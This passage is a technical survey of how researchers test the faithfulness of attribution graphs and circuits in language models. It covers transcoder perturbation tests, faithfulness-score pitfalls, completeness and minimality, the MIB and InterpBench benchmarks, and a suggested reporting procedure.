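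When researchers prune a graph, they count the removed nodes as errors too. On one acronym prompt, a graph of 236 nodes scored 0.87 for completeness, and the default graph of 55 nodes scored 0.70. Researchers compute both scores inside the local replacement model, so a graph could score 1 and still describe a mechanism that the original model doesn't use.

### Testing a graph on the original model

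To test a graph, a researcher changes a feature's activation and adds the resulting change to the MLP outputs of the original model. One feature writes to many layers, so adding its vectors one layer at a time could count its effect twice, because a change at layer 2 may already cause part of the change at layer 3. Ameisen and colleagues therefore choose a range of layers, compute the altered MLP outputs for the whole range in advance, and hold them fixed. From the end of the range, the model runs normally, except that attention patterns stay frozen.

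Haiku's graph for "36+59=" has one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the "ends in 6" features, the features in the last-digit pathway weakened and those for size hardly changed. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. Reversing the "ends in 9" features gave 91, although adding 6 and 6 would have given 92. The graph correctly predicted which pathway each change would disrupt, but not the last digit of the model's answer.

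Such tests are easier to pass than they look, because Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole supernodes, checked the direction of the effect rather than its size, and used the layer range that gave the largest effect. Switching a feature off often didn't change the answer, so they multiplied its activation by −1 or a more negative number. One supernode in an acronym graph had only a minor effect at a factor of −1 but a clear effect at −5.

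A direct edge is also almost certain to pass the test while attention is frozen, because the experiment then repeats the linear calculation that produced the edge. If the layer range ends where the target reads the stream, the result is guaranteed. If A activates B, B activates C, and C raises a logit, suppressing A will suppress B regardless, so only the effects on C and the logit are informative.

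### The section "Evaluating Mechanistic Faithfulness"

Ameisen and colleagues also ran three more systematic tests of the graphs. In the first, they ablated each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the KL divergence between the original model's outputs with and without the feature. On logarithmic scales, a feature's influence predicted this effect best, followed by its direct edge to the logit and then its activation.

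The second test compared pairs of features, again on 20 prompts. They ablated the earlier feature from its own layer through two layers later and measured the change in the later feature's activation as a share of its original value. The Spearman rank correlation between this change and the influence in the graph was 0.72. Few pairs had a large predicted influence and no effect, or the reverse. But influence has no sign, so the test used the absolute size of each change and could not detect an edge that excites a feature it should inhibit. Some of the agreement probably comes from direct edges, which are nearly certain to hold because attention is frozen.

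The third test is the most demanding because it covers the local replacement model as a whole. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to both models at a single token position, with attention frozen in both. They used three kinds of change:

- adding the vector with which a feature reads the stream;
- adding a random direction;
- changing the activation of an earlier feature.

They consider the third kind of perturbation closest to normal use, because a random direction may have little effect on the model and the replacement is most sensitive to the vector a feature reads with. At each later layer, they measured how the perturbation changed each model's activations and compared the two changes. Cosine similarity measures agreement in direction, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Normalised mean squared error measures agreement in both direction and size.

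One layer after the change, the cosine similarity averaged about 0.8 and the normalised error about 0.4. This error could come entirely from a difference in direction, because two changes of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a squared distance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. In the 10-million-feature transcoder, the similarity one layer after the change ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8, depending on the layer.

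The discrepancies compounded in later layers. The direction of the change drifted gradually, but its size could be far off. If the local replacement model's change grows to three times the length of the original's while the similarity stays at 0.8, the normalised error is 1 + 9 − 2 × 3 × 0.8 = 5.2, which is worse than the error of 1 from predicting no change. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause. In the original model, a change that lengthens the residual stream also raises the normalisation denominator, which damps the change. The local replacement model keeps the old denominator, so it lacks this damping. They conclude that the graphs predict effects reasonably well a few layers downstream and much worse many layers downstream.

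Larger transcoders did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, even though they reconstruct the MLP outputs better and give higher replacement scores. So a transcoder can imitate the activations better without imitating the mechanism better. Separate transcoders for each layer had about the same similarity in direction. Their normalised error was lower one layer after the change but grew slightly faster after that.

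### When an edge predicts −0.6 and the model shows −0.2

The hypothetical edge with a value of 0.6 predicts that switching off the source will change the target's preactivation by −0.6. A researcher who switches off the source in the original model and lets everything else respond might instead measure a change of −0.2.

The measured effect has the predicted sign but only a third of the predicted size (0.2 rather than 0.6). Under Madsen and colleagues' definition, the discrepancy is 0.4, so the edge is faithful only if the tolerance is at least that large. A rank correlation could miss this error, because it would still be 1 if every edge in the graph were three times too large. The normalised squared error would show it, at 0.4² / 0.2² = 4.

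The researcher should first check that the two numbers measure the same thing. The edge is a direct effect, and the experiment measured a total effect. If the source normally inhibits a third feature that excites the target, switching off the source also makes that feature more active. If this adds 0.4 to the target within the graph, the graph predicts a total change of −0.2, which matches the experiment. If it adds only 0.1, the graph predicts −0.5 and a gap of 0.3 remains.

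Repeating the experiment with parts of the model frozen can show where that gap comes from. If the change becomes −0.5 once the researcher freezes attention, the gap came from changes in the attention patterns. If the gap closes only when the researcher also freezes normalisation, changes in the normalisation denominators caused it. Any gap that remains after both steps comes from the MLP blocks, which respond to the change differently from the transcoder's features.

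### Why heads attend where they do

An attribution graph shows the information that attention heads carry between tokens but not why they attend to those tokens. For some behaviours, this omits the whole explanation. In the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally" because a head attends to the token that followed "Aunt" earlier. Haiku's graph has edges from "Sally" to the prediction but doesn't show the search for "Aunt".

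The same happened when Haiku had to choose the year the Second World War ended from three lettered options. The graph showed that information came from option B, but not how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues had to find by hand three features that seem to mark correct answers, and interventions showed that these features matter. The researchers' perturbation experiments also freeze attention, so the standard tests can't expose this gap.

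A head's attention score can be split up in a similar way to a preactivation. It is the product of a query and a key, so if both come from sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

score = Σ a_m · b_n · (q_m · k_n)

Here a_m is the activation of a feature at the reading position, and q_m is what that feature contributes to the query. Likewise, b_n is the activation of a feature at the position being read, and k_n is what that feature contributes to the key. For "Aunt Sally", the large term should pair a feature for "the current word is Aunt" with one for "the previous word was Aunt". With about 100 active features at each position, a single score has about 10,000 terms, and the behaviour may be spread over several heads.

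Anthropic later extended circuit tracing to attention by adding sparse autoencoders on attention or the residual stream (Kamath and colleagues, 2025, cited in *circuit-tracer*, an open-source implementation of the original method by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025). A sparse autoencoder breaks up the activations at one point in the network into features, whereas a transcoder imitates the step from an MLP's input to its output. The extension has not become standard in open tools. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), a library for training cross-layer transcoders, still freezes attention and lists attention attribution as future work.

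### Scores from open-source transcoders

Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. They also report that their transcoders explain 70% to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs. Training the Llama transcoder, which has 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. These results confirm that groups outside Anthropic can train transcoders whose graphs contain little influence from error nodes. The scores don't measure faithfulness, because computing them doesn't involve perturbing the model.

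Draye and colleagues also tried training for the replacement score directly, but this made training unstable, so they minimise reconstruction error instead. Larger transcoders did worse in Anthropic's perturbation test, so a high score on either measure makes a graph worth testing but isn't enough reason to trust it.

### Swapping features, with random features as a control

A feature swap can change an answer simply because a large intervention disrupts the model. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) controlled for this with random features. They used Gemma-2-2B and a public cross-layer transcoder with about 2.5 million features. Their method tests each feature on several variants of the prompt, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin", and uses fixed rules to sort the features into labelled supernodes.

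They then tried to change the model's answer from one state capital to another. The prompts were "the capital of the state containing" followed by a city. They suppressed the features for one state's city, name and capital, and amplified those for another state. A swap counted as a success if the new capital appeared in the model's continuation. The control used the same number of features from the same layers, but outside every labelled supernode. Attention could change in response to the intervention, so direct edges were not guaranteed to pass the test.

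| Task | Swaps | Success with labelled features | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

For each swap, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of features, searched for a strength that worked, starting from a factor of 20, and counted the best result. They ran the same search for the random features, so the search doesn't explain the difference. Because of the search, though, the success rates show what the features can do under strong amplification, not how often a single planned intervention would work.

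A second control chose features by their influence in the graph and ignored the labels. It succeeded in 6 of 49 swaps aimed at Austin, even with about 100 features per swap. The labelled supernodes succeeded in 40, and supernodes that a person had made for the Austin graph succeeded in 38. Many of the most influential features probably represent what all the prompts share, such as the word "capital", and changing those can't replace one state with another.

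The two Austin maps differ much more in their coverage scores than in their success rates. The automatic map groups 458 features and has a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. The human map contains 21 features, with scores of 0.70 and 0.30. The human map was almost as useful for steering, even though it left out more of the computation.

These experiments are better evidence for the feature labels than for the edges between features. Some of the amplified features directly promote the target capital as the next word. Amplifying them can produce "Austin" even if the graph is wrong about how the model gets from "Dallas" to "Austin".

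### Graph-guided interventions in an image generator

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applied the method to FLUX.1[schnell], a diffusion model that turns random noise into a picture in four steps. The model processes the words of the prompt and the patches of the image in separate streams, which exchange information through attention. Mazur and colleagues trained one transcoder per stream for each of the first 16 blocks. Each graph explains one feature at one step, not a whole picture. In the pruned graphs, 46% of the input to a target image feature came from other features and 30% from errors. For target text features, 84% came from other features.

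In one set of graphs, the share of influence from the text stream fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last, which implies that editing text features should work only in the early steps. Suppressing the features for "cat" in the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of the pictures, while suppressing them in the last two removed it from none of 36. Annotators judged the pictures without knowing which intervention had produced them.

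In another experiment, Mazur and colleagues tested the ranking of edges. In the graphs for a feature that responds to reflections, one earlier feature had an edge about ten times as large as any other. Suppressing it removed or clearly weakened the reflection in 44 of 85 pictures. As a control, they suppressed two features from the same layer with edges about 1% as large, using the same strength. None of the 85 pictures changed.

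The hardest comparison for the graphs was with simpler ways of choosing features. FLUX tends to paint a "white stop sign" red. Mazur and colleagues suppressed a feature for red together with three others, which they chose by different rules, on 240 pictures per rule:

| How they chose the other three features | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention at all | 36.2% | 0.8% |
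| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Most active compared with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| From the attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph produced the right colour 5.4 percentage points more often than the co-activation rule, which was not a statistically significant difference, and it destroyed fewer objects. The colour gap was larger on two other image models, 81.9% against 62.7% on FLUX.1[dev] and 65.7% against 41.4% on SD3.5-medium, but those results were evaluated only with a vision-language model. For this task, simply counting which features fire together therefore achieves much of what the graph does.

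Mazur and colleagues found their examples by inspecting roughly 2,000 features and building about 150 graphs, keeping those that suggested a testable hypothesis. Some graphs led to interventions that worked, but the results don't show how often a randomly chosen graph would do so.

### Two mechanisms with the same outputs

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* raises a more basic objection to circuit tracing, which is that comparing outputs can distinguish two mechanisms only if their outputs differ on at least one test. If a transcoder's outputs always match the original model's, the transcoder counts as faithful even if its readable features correspond to nothing in the original.

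A cross-layer transcoder may match the original model's output but misrepresent how the model computes it. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer show a chain of seven Copenhagen features that strengthen one another from layer to layer. The cross-layer transcoder shows a few features in layer 1 that write to all later layers at once. Both can give "Denmark". If the original model strengthens the signal step by step, the shorter graph is easier to read but has the wrong causal structure, and an intervention in a middle layer would affect the two differently. For a similar prompt, paths averaged 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graphs and 3.7 in those from separate transcoders.

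Researchers measure the effects of interventions in the original model, not the replacement. In Anthropic's companion study, researchers asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph included active features for Texas on the path to "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, Haiku itself answered "Sacramento". The experiment could have failed, because a transcoder that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that don't appear in the original model.

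This reply only partly answers the objection, because the features that the researchers manipulate still belong to the transcoder. Adding a strong California signal might make the model output "Sacramento" even if it normally gets from Dallas to Austin without representing Texas, much as patching along a single direction can activate a dormant pathway. Suppressing the Texas features alone is less open to this problem, since it adds no new answer. Even if a graph passes both tests, other graphs might pass them too.

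A check would be more independent if the intervention used no transcoder features. The graph specifies a layer and token position where the model should represent Texas. A researcher can replace the original model's activation there with its activation from a matched prompt about Oakland, and see whether the answer changes to "Sacramento". Repeating the patch at layers and positions where the graph has no Texas features would test whether the graph locates the step correctly.

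## Testing whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour

A circuit can include correctly identified steps and still leave out something the behaviour depends on, so researchers also test the circuit as a whole. They keep the circuit, ablate everything else, and measure how much of the full model's performance remains.

### The faithfulness score

Let m be the measure of the behaviour, usually the logit difference averaged over many prompts. Researchers compute it for the full model N, for the circuit C with everything outside it ablated, and for the model with everything ablated, written ∅. The faithfulness score is

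f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

If the full model has a logit difference of 3.5, the circuit 2.9 and the fully ablated model 0.5, the score is 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.8.

Subtracting m(∅) removes credit for performance that the fully ablated model also achieves. For example, if the fully ablated model guesses at random on a task with three possible answers, a circuit that also guesses has an accuracy of 33% but a faithfulness score of 0. Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% for indirect object identification is the ratio m(C) / m(N), without the subtraction. The two formulas agree if the fully ablated model favours neither name.

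The score can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer. It falls below 0 if the circuit does worse than the fully ablated model.

A researcher could also test the circuit by denoising its components in a corrupted run. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that this test is easier to pass, because clean information can also flow through edges that the circuit leaves out.

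### Completeness and minimality

A circuit can score 1 and still lack components that the model uses, or contain components that do nothing. Completeness and minimality cover these two errors:

- A circuit is complete if removing any set K of its components has the same effect on the circuit as on the full model, so that m(C without K) ≈ m(N without K).
- A circuit is minimal if every component v in it matters. For each v, there must be some set K of the other components such that removing v as well as K clearly changes m(C without K). K can be empty.

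Suppose a model outputs 1 if component A or component B is active and 0 otherwise, while component D does nothing. Three circuits all have a faithfulness score of 1:

| Circuit | Complete? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|
| A | No: without A, the circuit outputs 0 but the full model outputs 1 | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes |
| A, B and D | Yes | No: removing D never changes anything |

The definition of minimality includes K because of backups like B, which matters only once A is gone. Removing B while A is in place changes nothing, so a test that removed single components from the intact circuit would wrongly suggest that B is useless.

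An incomplete circuit gives wrong predictions about some interventions. For example, a circuit for indirect object identification that left out the backup heads could reproduce the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts, but it would wrongly predict that disabling the Name Mover Heads ruins performance.

Testing completeness or minimality in full takes a lot of computation. A circuit of 26 heads has 2²⁶ subsets, or about 67 million, so researchers test a sample of them or remove the whole circuit at once, as Chen and colleagues did. Instead of testing minimality, researchers often count edges and prefer the smaller of two equally faithful circuits. Some limit on size is essential because the whole network is perfectly faithful and complete.

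### Averaging over prompts

The score also depends on the order in which a researcher averages and divides. Take two prompts with these logit differences:

| | Full model | Circuit | Fully ablated model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 2.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

The ratio of the means is 2 / 2.5 = 0.8, while the mean of the ratios is 0.5. The ratio of means gives more weight to prompts where the full model has a large logit difference, so the circuit's complete failure on prompt 2 lowers this ratio only slightly. The mean of ratios counts both prompts equally.

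For the indirect object circuit, the difference goes the other way. Wang and colleagues used the ratio of means, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores from the mean of ratios. This is probably because the mean of ratios is very sensitive to prompts on which the full model's logits for the two names are nearly equal. If the full model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the ratio is 200, or 20,000%. Miller and colleagues found prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The ratio of means is therefore safer to use as the main score, provided that the spread over prompts is reported with it.

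### How the 87% moved

Wang and colleagues' score came from one particular combination of choices. They ablated whole heads, kept the circuit's heads only at the token positions where the circuit uses them, and replaced outputs with averages over about seven corrupted prompts per sentence template. Miller and colleagues left the circuit as it was and varied the test:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
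|---|---|
| Replace outputs with those from another corrupted prompt instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position, not only at specified ones | Lower |
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Use more corrupted prompts to compute the average | Steadily higher |
| Name the recipient second ("John and Mary … John gave") instead of first | Higher |

The drop from using another prompt's outputs was statistically clear when they ablated heads, but not when they ablated edges. When they ablated edges at specified positions, which corresponds most closely to the circuit Wang and colleagues proposed, the median score was well over 100%. Some other combinations gave scores below 0%. Miller and colleagues argue that such scores would have made the original researchers less confident in their circuit and might have led them to include different edges.

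Results varied widely between prompts even when the test stayed the same. The middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, so an average near 100% can come from overshooting on some prompts and undershooting on others. A circuit that reproduced the model's mechanism should do about equally well on all of them. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

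Miller and colleagues found similar problems in two other published circuits. One comes from a four-layer model made only of attention heads and predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation. Its discoverers had described it in terms of edges but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges, the circuit gave the right answer much more often with average replacement values than with values from another prompt. Depending on which replacement values they used, the discoverers might have trusted their circuit more than they did or much less. Restricting the circuit to its stated token positions also gave low scores, which suggests that its activity at other positions contributes significantly to the result.

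The other circuit, in Pythia-2.8B, recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Its accuracy was far lower when the replacement values came from another prompt than when they were averages. With values from another prompt, neither the circuit nor the fully ablated model was ever right. With averages, the fully ablated model was right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. The other prompt always named an athlete from a different sport, so its activations pushed the model towards a wrong answer instead of only removing information about the sport. This result doesn't refute the original work, which aimed to find where the model recalls the fact and didn't claim to have the full circuit.

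### The ablation partly defines the task

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts alone doesn't determine a correct circuit. Their clearest evidence comes from Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into the weights of a small transformer, so the algorithm is known exactly. At each position, one such program outputs the share of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the input y, x, z, x, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5.

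In the compiled model, an attention head in the second layer reads directly from the input, but it uses only the token positions from that edge. Whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on the ablation. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing the edge's message with one from another prompt changes nothing that the head uses, and the correct circuit for that ablation leaves the edge out. Replacing the message with zeros destroys the positions, so the correct circuit for zero ablation includes the edge.

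The 2023 paper that introduced ACDC had compared three search methods on this model and one other. Its searches used values from other prompts, but it graded the results against the circuit for zeros, and all three methods appeared to miss edges. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on edges and graded all three against the circuit for values from other prompts. All three recovered that circuit perfectly.

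In indirect object identification, replacing activations outside the circuit with their averages over corrupted prompts preserves what those prompts have in common, such as the information that the next word should be a name. The circuit then only has to select the right name. Replacing the activations with zeros removes that information, so the circuit also has to determine that a name comes next. The same circuit could therefore correctly score 0.9 with averages and 0.4 with zeros.

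This argument covers only some of the variation. Changing the replacement value changes what the circuit has to compute. Using more prompts to estimate an average, or dividing before averaging, affects only the quality of the measurement, so a researcher can settle those two choices by using a large sample and a stable formula.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

If every research group uses its own test, we can't tell from their scores which search method is best. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) therefore provides a shared benchmark. It pairs each prompt with a corrupted prompt, which always supplies the replacement values, and uses the same faithfulness formula throughout. The final scores come from private test data that method developers can't see. For indirect object identification, these data contain names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

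The benchmark has four tasks:

- indirect object identification;
- adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits;
- multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?";
- ARC, a set of school science questions in an easy and a harder version.

The five models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion), Llama-3.1 (8 billion) and a model with a known circuit. GPT-2 small is used only for indirect object identification, because it gets almost all the other questions wrong.

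Earlier papers had used "faithfulness" both for how well a circuit performs and for how closely it matches the full model. Mueller and colleagues separate these goals. Let C_k be the circuit that a method finds when it may keep a share k of the edges. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the circuit–model distance (CMD) are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

A higher CPR is better, and the best CMD is 0. If f were 0.6 for half of the circuit sizes and 1.4 for the other half, CPR would be 1.0 and CMD 0.4. CPR suits a search for components that promote a behaviour, while CMD is better for explaining everything the model does on the task, including the parts that lower its performance.

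In practice, the benchmark measures f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and joins the points with straight lines. This gives both measures a baseline that isn't obvious from their formulas. If f is 0 for every circuit with up to half of the edges and 1 for the full model, the last line segment alone gives a CPR of 0.25, and the CMD is 0.75. Choosing edges at random gives a CMD of 0.68 to 0.75 across the benchmark. A CPR of 0.26 therefore means that a method found almost nothing.

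Small circuits also have very little effect on the integrated measures. If a method failed completely at every size up to 1% of the edges, which is about 320 edges in GPT-2 small, and was perfect from 2% upwards, its CMD would be about 0.014. The integrated measures mostly reflect circuits with more than a tenth of the edges, so a researcher who wants a circuit small enough to read should look at f at that size.

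### How the methods ranked

The table gives results on the private test data, reported in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). Each cell lists the numbers for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the same task in Qwen-2.5, and multiple choice in Qwen-2.5, in that order.

| Method | CMD (lower is better) | CPR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
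| Random edges | 0.75, 0.72, 0.73 | not reported |
| EAP with average activations | 0.29, 0.18, 0.21 | 0.29, 0.71, 0.29 |
| EAP with matched prompts | 0.03, 0.15, 0.07 | 1.20, 0.26, 0.85 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03, 0.02, 0.08 | 1.85, 1.63, 1.16 |
| Patching every edge | not reported | 2.30, 1.21, 0.85 |
| Combined scores (2025 entry) | 0.03, 0.02, 0.04 | 2.43, 1.88, 1.19 |
| Improved edge selection (2025 entry) | 0.02, 0.01, 0.08 | 1.89, 1.71, 1.04 |
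| IPE (2025 entry) | 0.02, 0.57, not reported | 2.24, 0.35, 0.45 |

Mueller and colleagues concluded that gradient-based attribution and learned masks work best. EAP-IG is a strong baseline on both measures, but it isn't always the best method. On the harder science questions in Llama-3.1, its CMD was 0.22, worse than the 0.18 for plain EAP. In the same model, its CMD was close to 0 for indirect object identification and arithmetic, so circuits for familiar, narrow tasks match the model better than circuits for realistic questions do.

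The gap between the two versions of EAP supports Miller and colleagues' point about matching the ablations. The version that estimates its scores from average activations did much worse in a test that uses matched prompts, but it might not do worse in a test that uses averages.

In GPT-2 small, EAP-IG has a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03. These numbers must come from different circuits built from the same scores, because circuits that average 1.85 are, on average, at least 0.85 away from 1. The obvious way to get both numbers is to choose edges by signed score for CPR, which drops edges that hurt performance, and by absolute score for CMD, which keeps them. Circuits with a CPR of 1.85 have, on average, a much larger logit difference than the full model, so they contain helpful edges but don't reproduce the model's behaviour well.

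The 2025 entries came from a competition at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models. Three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the scores from three kinds of EAP and from an edge-pruning run that started from EAP-IG scores. Another discarded edges whose scores changed sign between data samples, reserved a fixed share of the circuit for edges with positive scores, and chose the final set by solving an optimisation problem instead of adding one edge at a time. The third entry was Brunello and colleagues' method for isolating single routes.

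Arad and colleagues report gains, but the best method depends on the measure. The gains in CMD over the best earlier methods are mostly about 0.01. The entry with improved edge selection did much worse than EAP-IG on multiple choice in Llama-3.1, with a CMD of 0.45 against 0.14. Many results are missing, especially for the larger models, and the competition didn't compare running times. The organisers kept the leaderboard open, so later entries may have changed the standings since late 2025.

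A separate track of the benchmark tests what a component represents, which the faithfulness score doesn't cover. Entrants claim, for example, that certain directions in an activation encode the country a city is in. The test copies the values along those directions from a prompt about another city and counts how often the answer changes as predicted. Mueller and colleagues found that features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary dimensions of the activation. A trained projection did best among the baselines, and nonlinear versions improved on it in 2025. Arad and colleagues caution that a sufficiently flexible projection can find a variable that the model doesn't use, because the projection learns to compute it.

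### Training a transformer to contain a known circuit

Different circuits can score equally well on faithfulness, so a high score doesn't prove that a search found the right one. Checking that requires a model whose circuit is already known. Tracr produces such models, but most of their weights and activations are zero, which makes them quite unlike trained networks. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) instead provides 86 small transformers, each trained to contain a given circuit. Nearly all of these circuits come from Tracr programs.

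Their method starts by pairing each component of the known circuit with a component of the new transformer. The transformer also has heads that aren't paired with anything. Training then penalises three kinds of error:

1. Run the circuit and the transformer on one input, and give a pair of matching components the values they have on another input. Any difference between the two outputs is an error.
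2. Swap the value of an unpaired component in the same way. Any departure from the correct output is an error.
3. Run the transformer without changes. Any wrong output is an error.

An older method used only the first and third penalties. The second rules out transformers in which swapping a component outside the circuit changes the output. For example, suppose the circuit is one component that computes 3x + 2, and the transformer adds up three components: A = 3x + 2, B = x and C = −x. Only A has a partner in the circuit. Without swaps, the output is always right because B and C cancel. At x = 1, it is 5 + 1 − 1 = 5. Replacing A with its value at x = 2 also gives the right result, 8 + 1 − 1 = 8. But replacing B with its value at x = 2 gives 5 + 2 − 1 = 6, although B isn't supposed to affect the output.

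Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main models until they passed every such swap on validation data. In those models, swapping components inside the circuit often changed the output, while swapping components outside it had little effect. Models trained by the older method often failed this check.

They then ran five search methods on the 16 models and compared edge AUROC. ACDC did best, though EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from it. ACDC clearly outperformed a method that learns a mask over whole components. Earlier comparisons, which used a few tasks and circuits found by hand, had not separated these two methods, so testing on models whose circuits are known can reveal differences that testing against hand-found circuits does not.

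### What a known circuit does not show

Success on these models is weak evidence about ordinary ones. They are very small, and each performs a single algorithm, whereas a language model runs many computations through the same components. Their training also removes some of what makes real circuits hard to find. The second penalty tends to discourage unpaired components from taking over when another component fails, so these models have nothing closely resembling GPT-2 small's backup heads outside the known circuits.

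Plain EAP did poorly in these tests. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training the models to perfection made their gradients very small, which hurt methods that rely on a single gradient. They regard their models as a minimum standard, meaning that a method that fails on them won't be faithful in large models either. EAP is a counterexample, since its CMD for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small matches EAP-IG's.

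The rankings also disagree in the other direction. The benchmark's fifth model performs indirect object identification with a known circuit. On that model, EAP reached an edge AUROC of 0.78 with average activations and 0.73 with matched prompts, while EAP-IG reached 0.71. On ordinary models, EAP with average activations had by far the worst CMD of these three. One artificial model is little evidence, but this result does not suggest that the method that best recovers a known circuit will also be the most faithful on other models.

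Even when the circuit is known, the test result depends on the type of ablation. Gupta and colleagues found that only components inside the circuit had an effect when they replaced activations with averages, but that components outside it also had an effect when they used zeros. The training lets components outside the circuit contribute a constant to the output, which zero ablation removes. Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits may not be entirely true, though they consider zero ablation unreliable.

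Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for ordinary transformers. Tests against known answers are most useful for finding bugs and biases in a method. Evidence about a particular language model has to come from interventions on that model.

### Several checks instead of one score

CircuitKIT is a software library from Lexsi Labs that runs several such checks on the same circuit. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe six:

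- patching, which computes a faithfulness score after giving everything outside the circuit its values from the corrupted prompt;
- ablation, which computes the score with zeros or averages instead;
- stability, which repeats the search on new samples;
- robustness, which repeats the patching test on reworded or otherwise altered prompts;
- baselines, which compare the circuit with random circuits of the same size and with circuits chosen by the size of their weights;
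- generalisation, which tests the circuit on a related task without a new search.

Disagreements between checks show most clearly why it helps to run several. The next table compares methods on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The last column shows how many of 15 heads from the known circuit were among each method's 15 highest-scoring components.

| Search method | Patching score | Score with zeros | Known heads found |
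|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.000 | 0.883 | 9 |
| EAP-IG | 1.000 | 0.698 | 9 |
| EAP-GP | 1.000 | 0.217 | 10 |
| ACDC | 0.208 | 0.039 | 2 |
| IBCircuit | 0.490 | 0.709 | 5 |
| CD-T | 0.894 | 1.000 | 0 |

EAP-GP, which averages gradients along a different path from EAP-IG, ties for first on patching but comes second to last when activations are replaced with zeros. CD-T, which splits activations into relevant and irrelevant parts, is best with zeros, but none of the known heads are among its top 15 components, 12 of which are MLP blocks. This doesn't prove that CD-T is wrong, because the known circuit leaves out MLP blocks and CD-T's full circuit contains more than 15 components. ACDC's low scores are weak evidence about ACDC itself, because the test converted its set of edges into a fixed number of whole components.

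High patching scores can also be too easy to reach. In Llama-3.2-1B, the EAP-IG circuit scored 1.000 on the same task but kept 371 of 528 components. The circuit for Gemma-2-2B also scored 1.000, but it did only 1.2 times as well as a random circuit of the same size. When the components outside the circuit were set to zero instead of patched, its score was 0.244.

Clipping negative scores to zero hides information. Seth and colleagues looked for a circuit that makes Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct refuse harmful requests. The circuit they found had a patching score of 0.85, but its score was −2.61 when everything outside it was set to zero. The isolated circuit favoured compliance even more strongly than the full model does on harmless requests. A researcher who saw only a clipped score of 0 would conclude that the circuit had no effect.

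The developers ran these tests themselves, most of them with a single random seed. The results show that the checks can disagree, but they are not enough to rank the search methods.

### A reporting procedure

CircuitKIT's six checks include no test of completeness or minimality, so the procedure below adds them. It leaves out stability, which requires new searches.

1. Describe the test before giving a score. This includes the units, the prompts, the measure, the replacement value and the token positions. A circuit made of edges needs a test that ablates edges, and a circuit that specifies positions needs a test that respects them.
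2. Report m(N), m(C) and m(∅) as well as the score, and don't clip it. If m(N) and m(∅) are nearly equal, report the score as invalid. With values of 0.2 and 0.1, a circuit at 0.5 would score 4, which means nothing.
3. Use the ratio of means as the main score, and add the spread over prompts and the worst cases. Give separate results for each sentence format.
4. Repeat the test with at least two replacement values, including the one used in the search. If the results differ, explain what each version requires the circuit to compute.
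5. Plot the score against circuit size, and include random circuits of the same sizes. This shows whether the score comes from the choice of components or simply from keeping most of the network.
6. Test completeness by removing the whole circuit and several of its parts from the full model, and compare the effect of each part with its effect on the isolated circuit. Test minimality by removing components individually and together with their likely backups.
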